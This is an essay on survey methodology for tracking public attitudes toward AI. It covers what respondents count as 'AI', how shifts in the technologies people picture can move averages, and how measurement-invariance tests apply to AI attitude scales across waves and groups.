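In a recognition test, respondents say which technologies on a list are AI. This measures where they draw the boundary, but not what they think of first when they hear the term. Someone can agree that a spam filter uses AI without picturing one when a pollster asks whether AI worries her.

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, ran such a test on 2,000 American adults in June 2018. They asked people to tick which of ten applications use "artificial intelligence (AI)", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics", with each person randomly given one of the four terms. Among those asked about AI, 64% ticked social robots, 63% virtual assistants, 56% driverless cars and 55% smart speakers. Fewer than half ticked Google Search, Google Translate, Facebook's photo tagging or the recommendations on Netflix and Amazon.

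An unticked box is hard to interpret because at least some respondents were not paying attention. Among people who got the term "robotics", only 68% ticked industrial robots and 62% ticked social robots, even though both labels contain the word "robots". Zhang and Dafoe found that people who took unusually little or unusually much time over the survey were more likely to tick nothing. They also mention the "AI effect", the tendency to stop calling something AI once it becomes commonplace. In a tracking survey, this would mean that familiar and harmless uses keep dropping out of what respondents call "AI", while new and unsettling ones stay in.

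In December 2022, Pew gave 11,004 adults six multiple-choice questions, each with four possible answers and "not sure". *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023) reports that 68% picked out the fitness tracker as the device that uses AI, 65% the customer service chatbot and 51% the email service that filters spam. Three in ten got all six right. But the alternatives to the fitness tracker were a thermometer, a home Covid test and a pulse oximeter, so someone who doubts that a fitness tracker uses AI could still choose it as the most likely of the four.

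In August 2023, eight months later, YouGov asked another 1,000 people whether each of ten technologies was an example of AI. Of those asked, 76% said yes for a chatbot that answers customers' questions, 69% for a self-driving car, and only 46% for a fitness tracker. Ignoring the difference in format between the two polls, the share who called the fitness tracker AI fell 22 points, and the share who called the chatbot AI rose 11. The fall is probably due to the format, since YouGov's respondents had no thermometer to rule out. The rise might be due to ChatGPT, but we can't accept one change as real and dismiss the other without a survey that kept the format constant.

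Two recognition tests run only months apart can differ by about 15 percentage points. Gustafson, Goldberg and colleagues (2024), in *How Americans View AI Tools*, surveyed 1,527 Americans in November 2023 for the research firm XandY. Only about six in ten said that chatbots, virtual assistants and talking humanoid robots are examples of AI. The researchers suggest that people may reserve the term for technology that does not exist yet. But YouGov had found 76% for chatbots three months earlier, and it is hard to believe that so many people changed their minds in that time. Differences in wording and sampling can evidently produce a gap of that size, so a similar gap between two other surveys several years apart is weak evidence that the public's idea of AI has changed.

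A finer scale would help. In a survey for *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019), AI specialists saw pictures and descriptions of six technologies and rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they agreed that each was based on AI. They could then offer their own definition of AI. The same format would let the public separate clear cases from doubtful ones, and a tracker could detect weakening agreement that a technology was AI before people stopped calling it AI.

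What people count as AI affects their other answers. In the survey by Kennedy and colleagues, 44% of those who got all six questions right said they interacted with AI at least several times a day, compared with 12% of those who got two or fewer right. Some of this gap reflects real differences in use, because people who know more about AI also use the internet more. But two people who use the same phone in the same way can give different answers if only one counts music recommendations as AI. High scorers were also less likely to be more concerned than excited about AI (31% against 42%), but they were better educated too, so a broader idea of AI may not be the reason.

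### Asking right after the attitude question

Association questions show what "AI" brings to mind in general, but researchers tracking attitudes need to know what respondents had in mind when they answered the question about worry. The most direct way to find out is to ask them straight afterwards. In a *cognitive interview*, an interviewer goes through the questionnaire with one person at a time, asks them to think aloud, and follows up on anything unclear. This can uncover meanings that no list would contain, for example that a respondent was thinking of her son's job, or of three different technologies in turn. But such studies usually involve only a few dozen people, so they can show which meanings exist but not how common each one is.

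A *probe* is a short follow-up question suited to a large survey. After the concern question, respondents see something like "What kind of AI were you thinking of when you answered?" and type a few words. The pollster can put it to a random quarter of the sample to save time and money. The survey in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* used a related probe, which asked people to justify in writing their rating of their own AI expertise.

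Answers to probes can also mislead. Some people answer the original question without picturing anything, then make up an example when asked for one. Cohen's students were poor judges of what had shaped their opinions, though people can more easily report what they were thinking of than why they hold a view. Someone who has just said she is very worried may look for an example that justifies her answer.

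Question order also matters. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked for the first type of AI that comes to mind before asking about AI's impact on society, so a later wave without the open question would not be strictly comparable. Putting the open question after the attitude question protects the trend, but some respondents will then name a type of AI that justifies the attitude they just gave.

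### When the mix changes but opinions do not

If analysts knew what respondents meant by "AI", they could work out how much those meanings affect the results. YouGov's 2023 poll has most of the data needed for a trial calculation, because the people who said which type of AI came to mind also rated the effect of all ten types on society. The net rating in the table is the percentage of positive answers minus the percentage of negative ones, both taken from YouGov's tables.

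| Type of AI | First to mind | Positive | Negative | Net rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic automation systems | 20% | 30% | 28% | +2 |
| Text generation tools | 13% | 28% | 28% | 0 |
| Customer support chatbots | 10% | 24% | 38% | −14 |
| Virtual personal assistants | 9% | 27% | 28% | −1 |
| Image generation tools | 5% | 24% | 34% | −10 |
| Facial recognition tools | 5% | 26% | 34% | −8 |
| Content recommendation systems | 4% | 24% | 28% | −4 |
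| Voice recognition tools | 4% | 30% | 28% | +2 |
| Autonomous vehicles | 4% | 21% | 39% | −18 |
| Translation tools | 1% | 50% | 13% | +37 |
| AI in general | | 20% | 37% | −17 |

Suppose each respondent asked about "AI" rates the one type she has in mind. The average rating is then the sum, over all types, of the type's net rating *r* multiplied by the share of respondents who have that type in mind. If a share *m* of respondents switches from type *i* to type *j*, and each type's net rating stays the same, the average changes by *m* × (*r_j* − *r_i*).

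If 20% of respondents, the share that chose robotic systems in 2023, switched to customer support chatbots, the average would change by 0.20 × (−14 − 2), a fall of 3.2 points. A tracking survey would show attitudes toward AI worsening, even though nobody had changed their view of any technology. If the same people switched to text generation tools instead, the average would fall by only 0.4 points, since 0.20 × (0 − 2) = −0.4. If they switched to translation tools, it would rise by 7 points.

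The kind of chatbot therefore matters a lot. ChatGPT is a text generation tool, and people rated those about as well as robots, so by these ratings the average would hardly have changed if respondents had started thinking of ChatGPT instead of robots. Support chatbots are unpopular, but more than 60% of respondents would have to switch from robots to them to lower the average by ten points. A poll of 1,000 people couldn't reliably detect a change of 3.2 points, let alone 0.4.

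The calculation uses the whole sample's rating of each type of AI, but people who think of chatbots first may like them more or less than others do. The published tables can't be used to check this, because they break the ratings down by age, party and income but not by the type that came to mind. The calculation also assumes that each person has only one type in mind, counts "not sure" as neutral, and treats "entirely negative" the same as "more negative than positive".

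The last row of the table casts doubt on the most basic assumption, that people asked about "AI" rate the type they have in mind. AI in general scored −17, worse than every type except autonomous vehicles. Weighting the ten ratings by the shares in the first column gives an average of only about −3. To account for the difference, the quarter of respondents who chose "something else" or "not sure" would have to have given AI a net rating of nearly −60. It seems more likely that the word "AI" makes people think of something beyond the listed products, such as lost jobs or machines out of control. If so, part of what respondents mean by "AI" is a general idea, and asking which type comes to mind will not capture it.

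Ratings of specific technologies also change. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025), a British survey that asks about named uses of AI, found that concern had increased since 2022/23 for most of the technologies while their perceived benefits held steady. A change in what respondents mean by "AI" cannot easily explain this, because the questions name the technology. Naming the technology also helps with comparisons between groups. In YouGov's poll, adults under 30 gave AI in general a net rating of +2 and those over 65 gave it −32, a gap of 34 points. The gap was still 27 points when both groups rated text generation tools, so most of the disagreement between young and old remains when they rate the same thing.

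With the shares and ratings from two waves, an analyst can split the change in the average into two parts:

change = Σ (*s′* − *s*) × *r* + Σ *s′* × (*r′* − *r*)

Here *s* is the share of respondents with a given type in mind, *r* is its net rating, and the dash marks the second wave. The first sum measures the effect of the changed mix, and the second measures the effect of changed opinions. Suppose the share for support chatbots rises from 10% to 30%, the share for robots falls by the same amount, and the chatbots' rating falls from −14 to −19. The mix then contributes −3.2 points and opinion contributes 0.30 × (−5), or −1.5, for a total of −4.7.

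The psychologist who wants to know whether people changed their minds needs only the second sum, but the minister needs the total. The total also suits the approach in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), which treats people's changing interpretations of the terms as part of the opinion to be tracked. Both sums require ratings of the separate types in the first wave as well as the second. A tracking survey can therefore use this method later only if it starts asking about named technologies now, including some that few people have heard of yet.

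## Testing whether a scale works the same way in each wave

Researchers can also check a trend when a survey asks several questions about the same attitude. If people have grown more worried about AI, their answers should rise on every question about that worry, and most on the questions most closely tied to it. If only one answer rises, the cause is probably specific to that question. Tests of measurement invariance check for this statistically. They apply to a *scale*, a set of questions that measure one attitude, such as four statements about AI that respondents rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

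### The measurement model

The model treats worry as a *latent attitude*, which the analyst infers from the answers. For question *j* in wave *t*, the model is:

*y_jt* = *ν_jt* + *λ_jt* × *η_t* + *ε_jt*

Here *y* is a respondent's answer and *η* is her latent attitude. The *loading*, *λ*, is how much the answer changes with the attitude. The *intercept*, *ν*, is the average answer among people whose latent attitude is zero. The error, *ε*, is everything else that affects this one answer, such as a misread word.

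A latent attitude has no natural unit. Analysts often set its average to 0 and its standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) to 1 in the first wave, as in this made-up scale:

| Statement | Loading | Intercept |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "AI worries me" | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| 2. "AI will do society more harm than good" | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 3. "Companies are moving too fast with AI" | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| 4. "AI threatens jobs like mine" | 0.5 | 2.6 |

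Among people with an average level of worry, the four answers average 2.9. People one standard deviation more worried would average 3.9 on the first statement but only 3.1 on the fourth, because answers about one's own job depend on many things besides worry about AI.

Errors cancel out across a large sample, so the average answer to a question is *ν* + *λ* × *α*, where *α* is the average latent attitude in that wave. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, give a formula by the psychologist Frans Oort that splits a change in this average into three parts:

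change = (*ν_2* − *ν_1*) + (*λ_2* − *λ_1*) × *α_2* + *λ_1* × (*α_2* − *α_1*)

Suppose the intercept of the fourth statement rises from 2.6 to 2.7, its loading rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and average worry rises from 0 to 0.3. The average answer then rises by 0.28 points: 0.10 from the higher intercept, 0.03 from the higher loading, and 0.15 from greater worry. Only the 0.15, a little more than half of the total, is a change in attitude.

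### What each level of invariance permits

If intercepts and loadings stay the same, the first two parts of the formula are zero and all of the change is in the latent attitude. Researchers distinguish four levels of invariance, each adding a condition to the one before. The table is based on Leitgöb and colleagues.

| Level | What is the same in both waves | What an analyst may compare |
|---|---|---|
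| Configural | The same questions measure the same attitude | Nothing yet |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How the attitude relates to other things, such as age |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Also the average attitude |
| Strict | Also the spread of the errors | The same as for scalar |

With metric invariance, an analyst can check whether worry rises more steeply with age in 2026 than it did in 2021. A higher intercept adds the same amount to everybody's answer, so it cannot affect that relationship. But it raises the average that a tracker reports, so a claim that concern has grown requires scalar invariance. Most studies skip the strict level because it adds nothing to what they can compare.

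Oort also matched these levels to kinds of change much like those Golembiewski described. An intercept that differs between waves suggests that respondents have recalibrated the answer scale, which is beta change. A loading that differs suggests that the question has become more or less central to the attitude. If the questions no longer measure one attitude, respondents may have redefined the concept, which is gamma change. Even if these signs reliably indicate change, their absence doesn't rule it out, because people can attach a completely new meaning to "AI" without affecting any of the four levels.

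Some researchers doubt that a comparison needs invariance. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) describes this debate and reanalyzes a survey of trust in scientists from 68 countries and regions. Some country rankings changed with the method of scoring the answers. Whichever side is right, researchers should at least check whether their conclusions hold under a different scoring method.

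### Fitting the models in order

The usual test fits a series of models to the answers of individual respondents and checks at each step whether the fit gets much worse. For four questions and two separate samples, the data consist of 4 averages, 4 variances and 6 covariances in each wave, or 28 numbers in all. (A covariance measures how far two answers rise and fall together.)

1. The *baseline* or configural model gives each wave its own loadings, intercepts and error variances. That makes 24 estimates, which leaves 4 *degrees of freedom*, the number of independent ways in which the data could contradict the model.
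2. The metric model forces each loading to be the same in both waves. It has four fewer loadings to estimate, but the spread of the latent attitude may now differ between waves, so the degrees of freedom rise to 7.
3. The scalar model forces each intercept to be the same as well. The average latent attitude may now differ between waves, which brings the degrees of freedom to 10.

The step to the scalar model matters most for a trend. Until that step, the four intercepts can differ between waves, so they can fit any changes in the four average answers. The scalar model holds the intercepts equal across waves, so a single number, the change in average worry, has to account for all four changes in proportion to each question's loading, and the fit gets worse if it can't.

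### How much worse is too much

The traditional measure of misfit is the *chi-square* statistic, written χ². It grows with the gap between the data and the model's predictions, and also with the number of respondents. In a sample of 10,000, a trivial difference between intercepts can therefore produce a statistically significant rise in chi-square. Two other measures reduce this problem:

CFI = 1 − (χ² − *df*) / (χ²_0 − *df_0*)

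RMSEA = √[(χ² − *df*) / (*df* × *N*)]

The *comparative fit index* (CFI) compares the model with a baseline model, marked by the zeros, in which the questions are uncorrelated. It equals 1 when the fit is perfect. The *root mean square error of approximation* (RMSEA) adjusts the misfit for the degrees of freedom, *df*, and the number of respondents, *N*, and a perfect fit gives a value of 0. With several separate samples, programs usually multiply the RMSEA by the square root of the number of samples.

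In 2002, Cheung and Rensvold simulated comparisons between two groups and examined how 20 measures of fit changed when they forced parameters to be equal. They recommended the change in CFI, along with two less common measures, because it did not depend on sample size or model complexity. Their cut-off, still the most common, treats a fall in CFI of more than 0.01 as a failure of invariance. Meade, Johnson and Braddy, in *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, later simulated data that violated invariance. They too found such measures much less sensitive to sample size than chi-square, and better at detecting the violations.

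The usual cut-off for RMSEA, a rise of 0.015, comes from Fang Fang Chen's *Sensitivity of goodness of fit indexes to lack of measurement invariance* (2007), which also supports a cut-off of 0.01 for CFI. In two sets of simulations, Chen found that RMSEA and CFI responded about equally to differences in loadings, intercepts and error variances.

These cut-offs are conventions drawn from simulations, and researchers apply them differently. Ullrich, Becker and Scharf (2022), in *The Development of Gender Role Attitudes During Adolescence*, allowed CFI to fall by 0.02 and RMSEA to rise by 0.03 at the loading step, and allowed each to worsen by 0.01 at the intercept step. Schlechter, Meyer and Morina (2023), in *Comparison Is the Thief of Joy*, allowed RMSEA to rise by only 0.007. The same data could therefore pass under one study's cut-offs and fail under the other's.

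The two measures can also disagree. *Developing and validating a measure of L2-specific emotion regulation strategies*, a study of how language learners handle their emotions, tested several scales over time. When the researchers forced the intercepts of one scale to be equal, the scale failed on CFI, which fell by 0.018, but passed on RMSEA, which rose by 0.009. An analyst who chooses the measure after seeing the results can report either a pass or a failure, so it is better to choose beforehand.

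*Using ΔGoodness-of-Fit Indexes in Assessing Mean Structure Invariance* raises a more specific doubt about using these measures to test intercepts, because they were designed to judge how well a model reproduces covariances and their behavior is less clear for averages. This matters for a tracker, which always measures change in averages.

A small change in fit is also weak evidence that a scale works the same way in each wave if the baseline model fits badly. *Anger and Anxiety as Sequential Predictors of Fatigue* reports a baseline model for anger with a CFI of 0.854 and an RMSEA of 0.206, whereas Ullrich and colleagues required a CFI of at least 0.90 and an RMSEA below 0.08. Constraining the loadings and then the intercepts to be equal lowered CFI by only 0.001 and 0.003, and RMSEA improved to 0.185. These changes clearly pass the usual cut-offs, but they show only that the model fitted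 about as badly with the constraints as without them. Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, complains that researchers have long neglected to test the baseline model properly. The complaint is fair, since equal loadings mean little if the questions don't measure a single attitude.

Scales often pass the test for equal loadings but fail the test for equal intercepts. *Assessing Callous-Unemotional Traits Across Early Adolescence* tested an 11-question scale on about 700 young people in two waves. Requiring equal loadings changed CFI by 0.002, while requiring equal intercepts changed it by 0.051. Researchers could therefore use the scale to study what correlates with callousness in each wave, but not to report whether average callousness had risen.

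Many researchers never test whether their scale works the same way in each wave. *Fitting RI-CLPM Is Not Enough* (2026), a review of studies that followed the same people over time, identified 597 measures that needed an invariance test. Only 214 (36%) had one, and 98 (16%) had evidence of scalar invariance.

### Surveys that return to the same people

In a panel, a person's errors on the same question can be similar in each wave, whereas in a repeated cross-section the errors in different waves are unrelated. A translator may agree strongly that "AI threatens jobs like mine" in both 2021 and 2026, although she worries little about AI otherwise. Analysts therefore let the error for each question correlate with the error for the same question in the other wave. Without these correlations, the baseline model may fit badly for a reason unrelated to invariance, and analysts may mistake the translator's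 steady view of the threat to her job for a steady general attitude.

Ullrich and colleagues ran such a test on a scale of attitudes toward gender roles over about ten years. German students answered the questions in 1991, when they were about 13, and again in 1995, 1997 and 2001/2002, when they were about 24. CFI was 0.95 for the baseline model, 0.95 with equal loadings and 0.94 with equal intercepts, so the scale passed. The researchers compared averages only after this test, and they found that both sexes had become more egalitarian.

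The number of respondents in that study fell from 3,828 to 732. The researchers used an estimation method that keeps everyone who answered the first wave, even if they missed later ones. A similar method would suit trackers with overlapping samples, such as Pew's, if the analyst knows who answered twice.

### Answers in ordered categories

The model treats answers as if they could take any value, but respondents choose from a few options. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, analysts can usually ignore this with five or more options, as long as the answers are not too lopsided. With three or four options, which are common in opinion polls, a different model is safer.

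That model assumes that each respondent has an unobserved, continuous response to a question and picks an option according to where that response falls relative to cut points, or *thresholds*. A question with four options has three thresholds. Suppose the continuous responses follow a normal curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If people tick "very worried" when their response is above 1, about 16% will tick it. If the threshold drops to 0.75 because "very worried" has come to sound less extreme, about 23% will tick it, even though nobody's worry has changed.

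Thresholds replace intercepts, and analysts may test them earlier in the sequence. Schlechter and colleagues used a 12-question scale of attitudes toward comparing oneself with others, with 1,084 people in the first wave and 942 three months later. They constrained the thresholds to be equal across waves, then the loadings, then the error variances, and the scale passed. Words have little time to change their meaning in three months, so this result doesn't show that a scale would work the same way in 2021 and 2026.

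### One question that changes

The four statements about AI illustrate how the test catches a problem. Suppose worry stays the same from 2021 to 2026, but employers start mentioning AI when they cut staff. People now agree more readily with "AI threatens jobs like mine" than equally worried people did in 2021, so that statement's intercept rises by 0.5, from 2.6 to 3.1. The other three intercepts do not change. The scale average rises by 0.5 / 4 = 0.125, from 2.9 to 3.025, and a pollster who publishes only the average would report growing worry.

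The baseline model fits because each wave has its own intercepts, and the metric model fits because the loadings have not changed. The scalar model holds the intercepts equal across waves, so it can account for the rise in the fourth answer only through greater worry. The fourth answer has a loading of 0.5, so worry would have to increase by one standard deviation to raise it by half a point. That increase would also raise the first answer by 0.9 points, but the first answer has not changed.

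The model fits best with an increase in worry of about 0.12 standard deviations. It then predicts rises of 0.11, 0.10, 0.07 and 0.06 on the four statements, while the actual rises are 0, 0, 0 and 0.5. With 1,000 respondents in each wave and an error variance of 0.6 for every statement, chi-square would increase by nearly 180, when any increase above 7.8 is significant at the 5% level. CFI would fall by about 0.10, ten times the cut-off.

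A smaller shift, such as a 0.15 rise in the intercept, would lower CFI by 0.009, so the scale would pass on that measure, though a chi-square test would still show a significant change. The scale average would be wrong by less than 0.04 points, which would matter to few users of a tracker.

A failed test is a reason to inspect the question's content, as Wallin and Huang (2026) write in *Differential Item Functioning*, a review of methods for finding such questions. A failed test does not prove that the question is faulty. In this example, people really have changed their minds about jobs, but it would be a mistake to report that change as greater worry about AI in general.

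### A shift that the test cannot detect

Now let the intercepts of all four statements rise, each by the same constant *c* multiplied by its own loading. An answer in the second wave is then:

*ν_j* + *c* × *λ_j* + *λ_j* × *η* + *ε_j* = *ν_j* + *λ_j* × (*η* + *c*) + *ε_j*

The left side describes people whose worry has not changed but who answer every question differently, while the right side describes people whose worry has risen by *c* but whose answers depend on worry in the same way as before. The two sides are equal, so they imply the same answers from every respondent, and so the same averages, covariances and fit. A larger sample would not help tell them apart, and neither would more questions if their intercepts also rose in proportion to their loadings.

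With *c* = 0.5, the four answers rise by 0.45, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.25. The table compares this case with others, using the same error variance as before.

| What happens between the waves | Rise in statements 1 to 4 | Rise in scale average | Fall in CFI at the intercept step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept of statement 4 rises | 0, 0, 0, 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.10 |
| All intercepts rise by the same amount | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
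| All intercepts rise in proportion to their loadings | 0.45, 0.40, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Worry rises by half a standard deviation | 0.45, 0.40, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.35 | 0 |

When all the intercepts rise by half a point, the false rise in the average is four times as large as when only one does, but CFI falls much less. Chen's simulations also showed that the change in fit depends on the pattern of the shifts combined with the share of questions that shift. A tracker can therefore pass the test even when its estimate of change is badly wrong, provided the intercepts shift together.

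Similar loadings make this worse. Suppose the loadings were 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65, which many researchers would consider a better scale. If all four intercepts rose by half a point, CFI would fall by only about 0.002. If the metric model had fitted perfectly, RMSEA would rise from 0 to about 0.02, just enough to reveal the problem. If RMSEA had started at a more typical 0.05, it would improve slightly, because the scalar model spreads the misfit over more degrees of freedom. So if people started to use the answer scale more freely, agreeing half a point more with everything, the test could easily miss it.

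Wallin and Huang give the same proof for questions with two possible answers. They also show that if every loading grows by the same factor, the answers look exactly as they would if people's attitudes had moved further apart. An analyst might then report that the public had become polarized over AI when people had only begun to answer every question more strongly.

*DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses a model for yes-or-no questions in which the loadings are the same in both groups. It shows that, with at least three questions and very large samples, the data can distinguish any shift from a change in attitude unless the shift is in proportion to the loadings. The test is therefore still useful for detecting changes that affect some questions more than others.

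### Why a new meaning of "AI" may pass

A change of referent could easily take the undetectable form. Suppose the respondent who switches from voice assistants to chatbots finds chatbots more worrying. She will agree more with all four statements, especially those with high loadings, which depend most on worry. Her answers will change just as they would have if voice assistants had come to worry her more, and the model can't distinguish the two cases because it represents only how worried she is, not what she is worried about.

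The same holds if only half the public comes to think of chatbots as "AI". The average latent attitude rises and its spread may change, but the metric and scalar models allow for both. The test will detect the switch only if thinking of chatbots changes the answers to some statements out of proportion to their loadings. For example, it might make people fear for office jobs without making them much more worried overall.

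This also limits what passing the test can prove in real data. The German students' scale passed over ten years, but many of the students may have been thinking of their parents when they answered at 13, and of their own partners and careers at 24. If thinking of these new examples made all the egalitarian answers more attractive in proportion to the items' loadings, the results would look the same as if the students had changed their principles.

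To separate the two explanations, an analyst needs an assumption that the answers themselves cannot supply. Analysts usually assume that one question, the *anchor*, kept the same intercept and loading. If the anchor is valid, any proportional shift in the other questions can be detected because the anchor does not shift with them. Many programs use a reference question in this way to set the unit of the latent attitude, so an analyst can end up relying on an anchor she did not deliberately choose.

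Wallin and Huang give an example of how a wrong anchor distorts results. Five questions have equal loadings and shifts of 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8, so three are unchanged and two have changed. If the analyst anchors on the fifth question, its shift is set to zero. The others become −0.8, −0.8, −0.8 and −0.2, and the average attitude appears 0.8 higher than it is. The three unchanged questions now appear to have changed, and the model fits exactly as well as before.

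An analyst who does not know which questions are sound can instead assume that most are. In the same example, the median of the five shifts is zero, so treating the median as "no shift" gives the right answer. Chen and colleagues build a method on this idea. They show that such an approach needs at least two sound questions, and recommend relying on more. If more than half the questions are sound and the loadings are equal, their method picks the correct solution.

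That assumption is reasonable for a school exam in which a few questions favor one group of pupils, but much less convincing for a scale about AI, because every question contains the word whose meaning may have changed. A question about a named technology, such as facial recognition by the police, would be a more plausible anchor, provided it measures the same attitude as the other questions.

For the minister, scalar invariance is fairly good evidence that the average can be compared across waves, though people may still have changed how they use the answer scale in general. The psychologist still has to find out what respondents had in mind.

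### Why a single question cannot be tested

Most public trackers report trends from single questions, such as Pew's concern question. One question in one wave yields only two statistics, an average and a variance, but the model has at least three unknowns, which are the intercept, the loading and the error variance. Between two waves, a change in the average could come from a change in the intercept, the loading or the attitude, and the data cannot separate them. Any rise could therefore occur without a change in worry. No cut-off can help, because the data cannot contradict a model with only one question.

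An analyst who reports a trend in answers to a single question assumes invariance without being able to check it. Widaman and colleagues make this point about single measures in general in *Factorial Invariance Within Longitudinal Structural Equation Models* (2010), using a scale score as their example. A pollster who averages four questions and keeps only the average therefore can't check invariance either.

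Two questions are still too few to estimate the baseline model without extra assumptions. Three are enough, but the model then automatically fits each wave perfectly, as it did in the first wave of the gender-role study. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the questions measure one attitude. At least four questions are needed to test the baseline model as well as the loadings and intercepts.

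Each respondent also has to answer all the questions, because the test relies on covariances between the answers. If a pollster asks half the sample two of the questions and the other half the other two, an analyst can't calculate the covariances between the two pairs. Published toplines don't include any covariances, so an outside analyst needs the file of individual answers.

Long-running scales exist for other subjects. *Beyond Shared Thresholds* (2026) uses data from the GESIS Panel, a German survey that asked its members the same ten questions about the energy transition in 12 waves and the same four about refugees in 13. Pew's nearest equivalent is the six questions about AI's designers that it asked in both 2021 and 2024. An analyst with both data files could test these questions for invariance, though they do not measure worry about AI.

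## What tests of AI attitude scales have found, and what to do when one fails

Since 2020, psychologists have published several scales for attitudes toward AI, and researchers have tested a number of them for invariance. Nearly all of these tests compare groups surveyed at about the same time, such as men and women or Poles and Americans. Very few compare survey waves, which is the test a tracker needs.

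### Five scales

| Scale | Statements | Answers | A sample statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS) | 20 | 1 to 5 | "Much of society will benefit from a future full of Artificial Intelligence" |
| Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence scale (ATAI) | 5 | 0 to 10 | "AI will destroy humankind" |
| AI Attitude Scale (AIAS-4) | 4 | 1 to 10 | "I believe that AI will improve my life" |
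| ATTARI-12 | 12 | 1 to 5 | "I look forward to future AI developments" |
| ATTARI-WHE | 9 | 0 to 4 | "Artificial intelligence offers good solutions for many job tasks" |

GAAIS and ATAI give separate scores for favorable and unfavorable views. The other three give a single overall score, and ATTARI-WHE also gives separate scores for work, healthcare and education.

Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), who introduced ATTARI-12 in *Attitudes Towards AI*, argue that acceptance and fear are two ends of one spectrum, but their own data are less clear. A model with one general attitude fitted the answers of 490 Americans badly (CFI = 0.85), and the fit improved (CFI = 0.98) once the model let the six unfavorable statements share something beyond that attitude. The researchers attribute this to the wording, but hope and fear may also be partly separate. If so, a single score would hide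 a change like the one the Ada Lovelace Institute found in Britain, where concern rose while perceived benefits held steady.

AIAS-4 and ATTARI-WHE contain only statements favorable to AI, so they are doubtful choices for tracking worry. Talik, Talik and Grassini (2025) found that, in a Polish sample, AIAS-4 correlated at 0.83 with the favorable part of GAAIS but at only 0.48 with the unfavorable part.

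Both ATTARI scales begin with a definition of AI that mentions robots. Stein and colleagues call theirs an integral part of the measurement. The definition gives respondents in every wave the same starting point, though they can still read it and think of a chatbot. The two definitions differ slightly, since only the ATTARI-12 version describes AI as learning and "human-like", so a pollster who switched scales would change the definition as well as the questions.

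### AIAS-4 in Poland, Britain and the United States

Talik and colleagues compared the AIAS-4 answers of 511 Poles, 230 Britons and 300 Americans. The baseline model fitted almost perfectly. When they required equal loadings, CFI fell by only 0.003 but RMSEA rose from 0 to 0.031, twice the rise they allowed. They then let the loading of the fourth statement, "I think AI technology is positive for humanity", differ between countries, and the model passed. It failed when they required equal intercepts. CFI fell by 0.025 and RMSEA rose by 0.060, so they advise against comparing average attitudes between the three countries.

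They suggest that the fourth statement works differently because it is about humanity, while the other three are about the respondent's own life. The evidence for this is thin, because an RMSEA of 0.031 indicates a good fit by any usual standard and looked bad only compared with a perfect baseline. A simpler explanation is that the translations differ. The Polish version, as they print it, says that AI is positive for humanity "/" brings humanity benefits, and the English version lacks the second phrase.

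The last step may also have been too strict. The model with equal loadings has 9 degrees of freedom. Requiring equal intercepts for four statements across three countries adds 8, and letting the average attitude differ between countries should subtract 2, for a total of 15. The published model has 17, so it apparently held the average attitudes equal too. If it did, part of the misfit reflects only that Americans like AI more.

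The averages for each statement suggest that the scale would have failed anyway:

| Statement | Poland | UK | US | US lead over Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI will improve my life | 5.35 | 5.06 | 5.80 | 0.45 |
| 2. AI will improve my work | 4.98 | 5.09 | 5.53 | 0.55 |
| 3. I will use AI in the future | 5.83 | 6.19 | 7.14 | 1.31 |
| 4. AI is positive for humanity | 5.66 | 5.57 | 6.17 | 0.51 |
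| Average | 5.46 | 5.48 | 6.16 | 0.71 |

The four loadings are fairly similar, so a difference in attitude alone should produce four similar leads. Three of the leads are close to half a point, but the lead on the third statement, "I will use AI in the future", is more than twice as large. Americans may expect to use AI for reasons that have little to do with liking it, for example because their employers have bought it. The statement would also be risky in a tracker. As companies build AI into phones and office software, agreeing with it becomes closer to reporting a fact than giving an opinion, and agreement will rise even among people who dislike AI.

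### AIAS-4 among Spanish students

Gomez-Baya, Rodriguez-Sanchez and Garcia-Moro (2026), in *Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence and Gender Differences Among Spanish Emerging Adults*, gave the same four statements to 407 students at ten Andalusian universities in spring 2025. Men answered all four more favorably than women, by 1.23, 0.79, 0.59 and 1.03 points, in the order of the table above.

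The loadings were equal for both sexes, but the intercepts were not. Gomez-Baya and colleagues judged this by chi-square alone. It rose by 16.9 when the intercepts were constrained to be equal, and any rise above 7.8 is significant. CFI, calculated from their figures, fell by 0.011, so the scale only just fails by the usual cut-off.

They conclude that the gap between men and women comes from measurement bias rather than a real difference in attitude. The test shows only that men's leads on the four statements are out of proportion to the loadings, so at least one lead reflects something besides the general attitude. The whole gap could be bias only if all four statements favored men. That is possible, since a shift in every intercept can look like a change in attitude, but the data provide no evidence of it. If only the third statement is unbiased, men's attitudes are still more favorable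 by about 0.6 points, and if only the first is unbiased, by about 1.2.

It would help to know which statement is responsible, but the study's figures are confusing. It reports "intercepts" between 2.1 and 2.6, although the answers average between 5 and 8, so the "intercepts" are probably loadings.

### Chinese users of language models

In a third study, *Developing and Validating the Chinese Version of the Attitudes Toward Large Language Models Scale*, AlShakhsi, Yankouskaya and colleagues wrote two versions of the five ATAI statements, one about large language models in general ("I fear them") and one about the model the respondent uses most ("I fear it"). They compared 423 lighter users with 153 heavier ones and report that both versions passed the test, with loadings, intercepts and error variances equal between the two groups.

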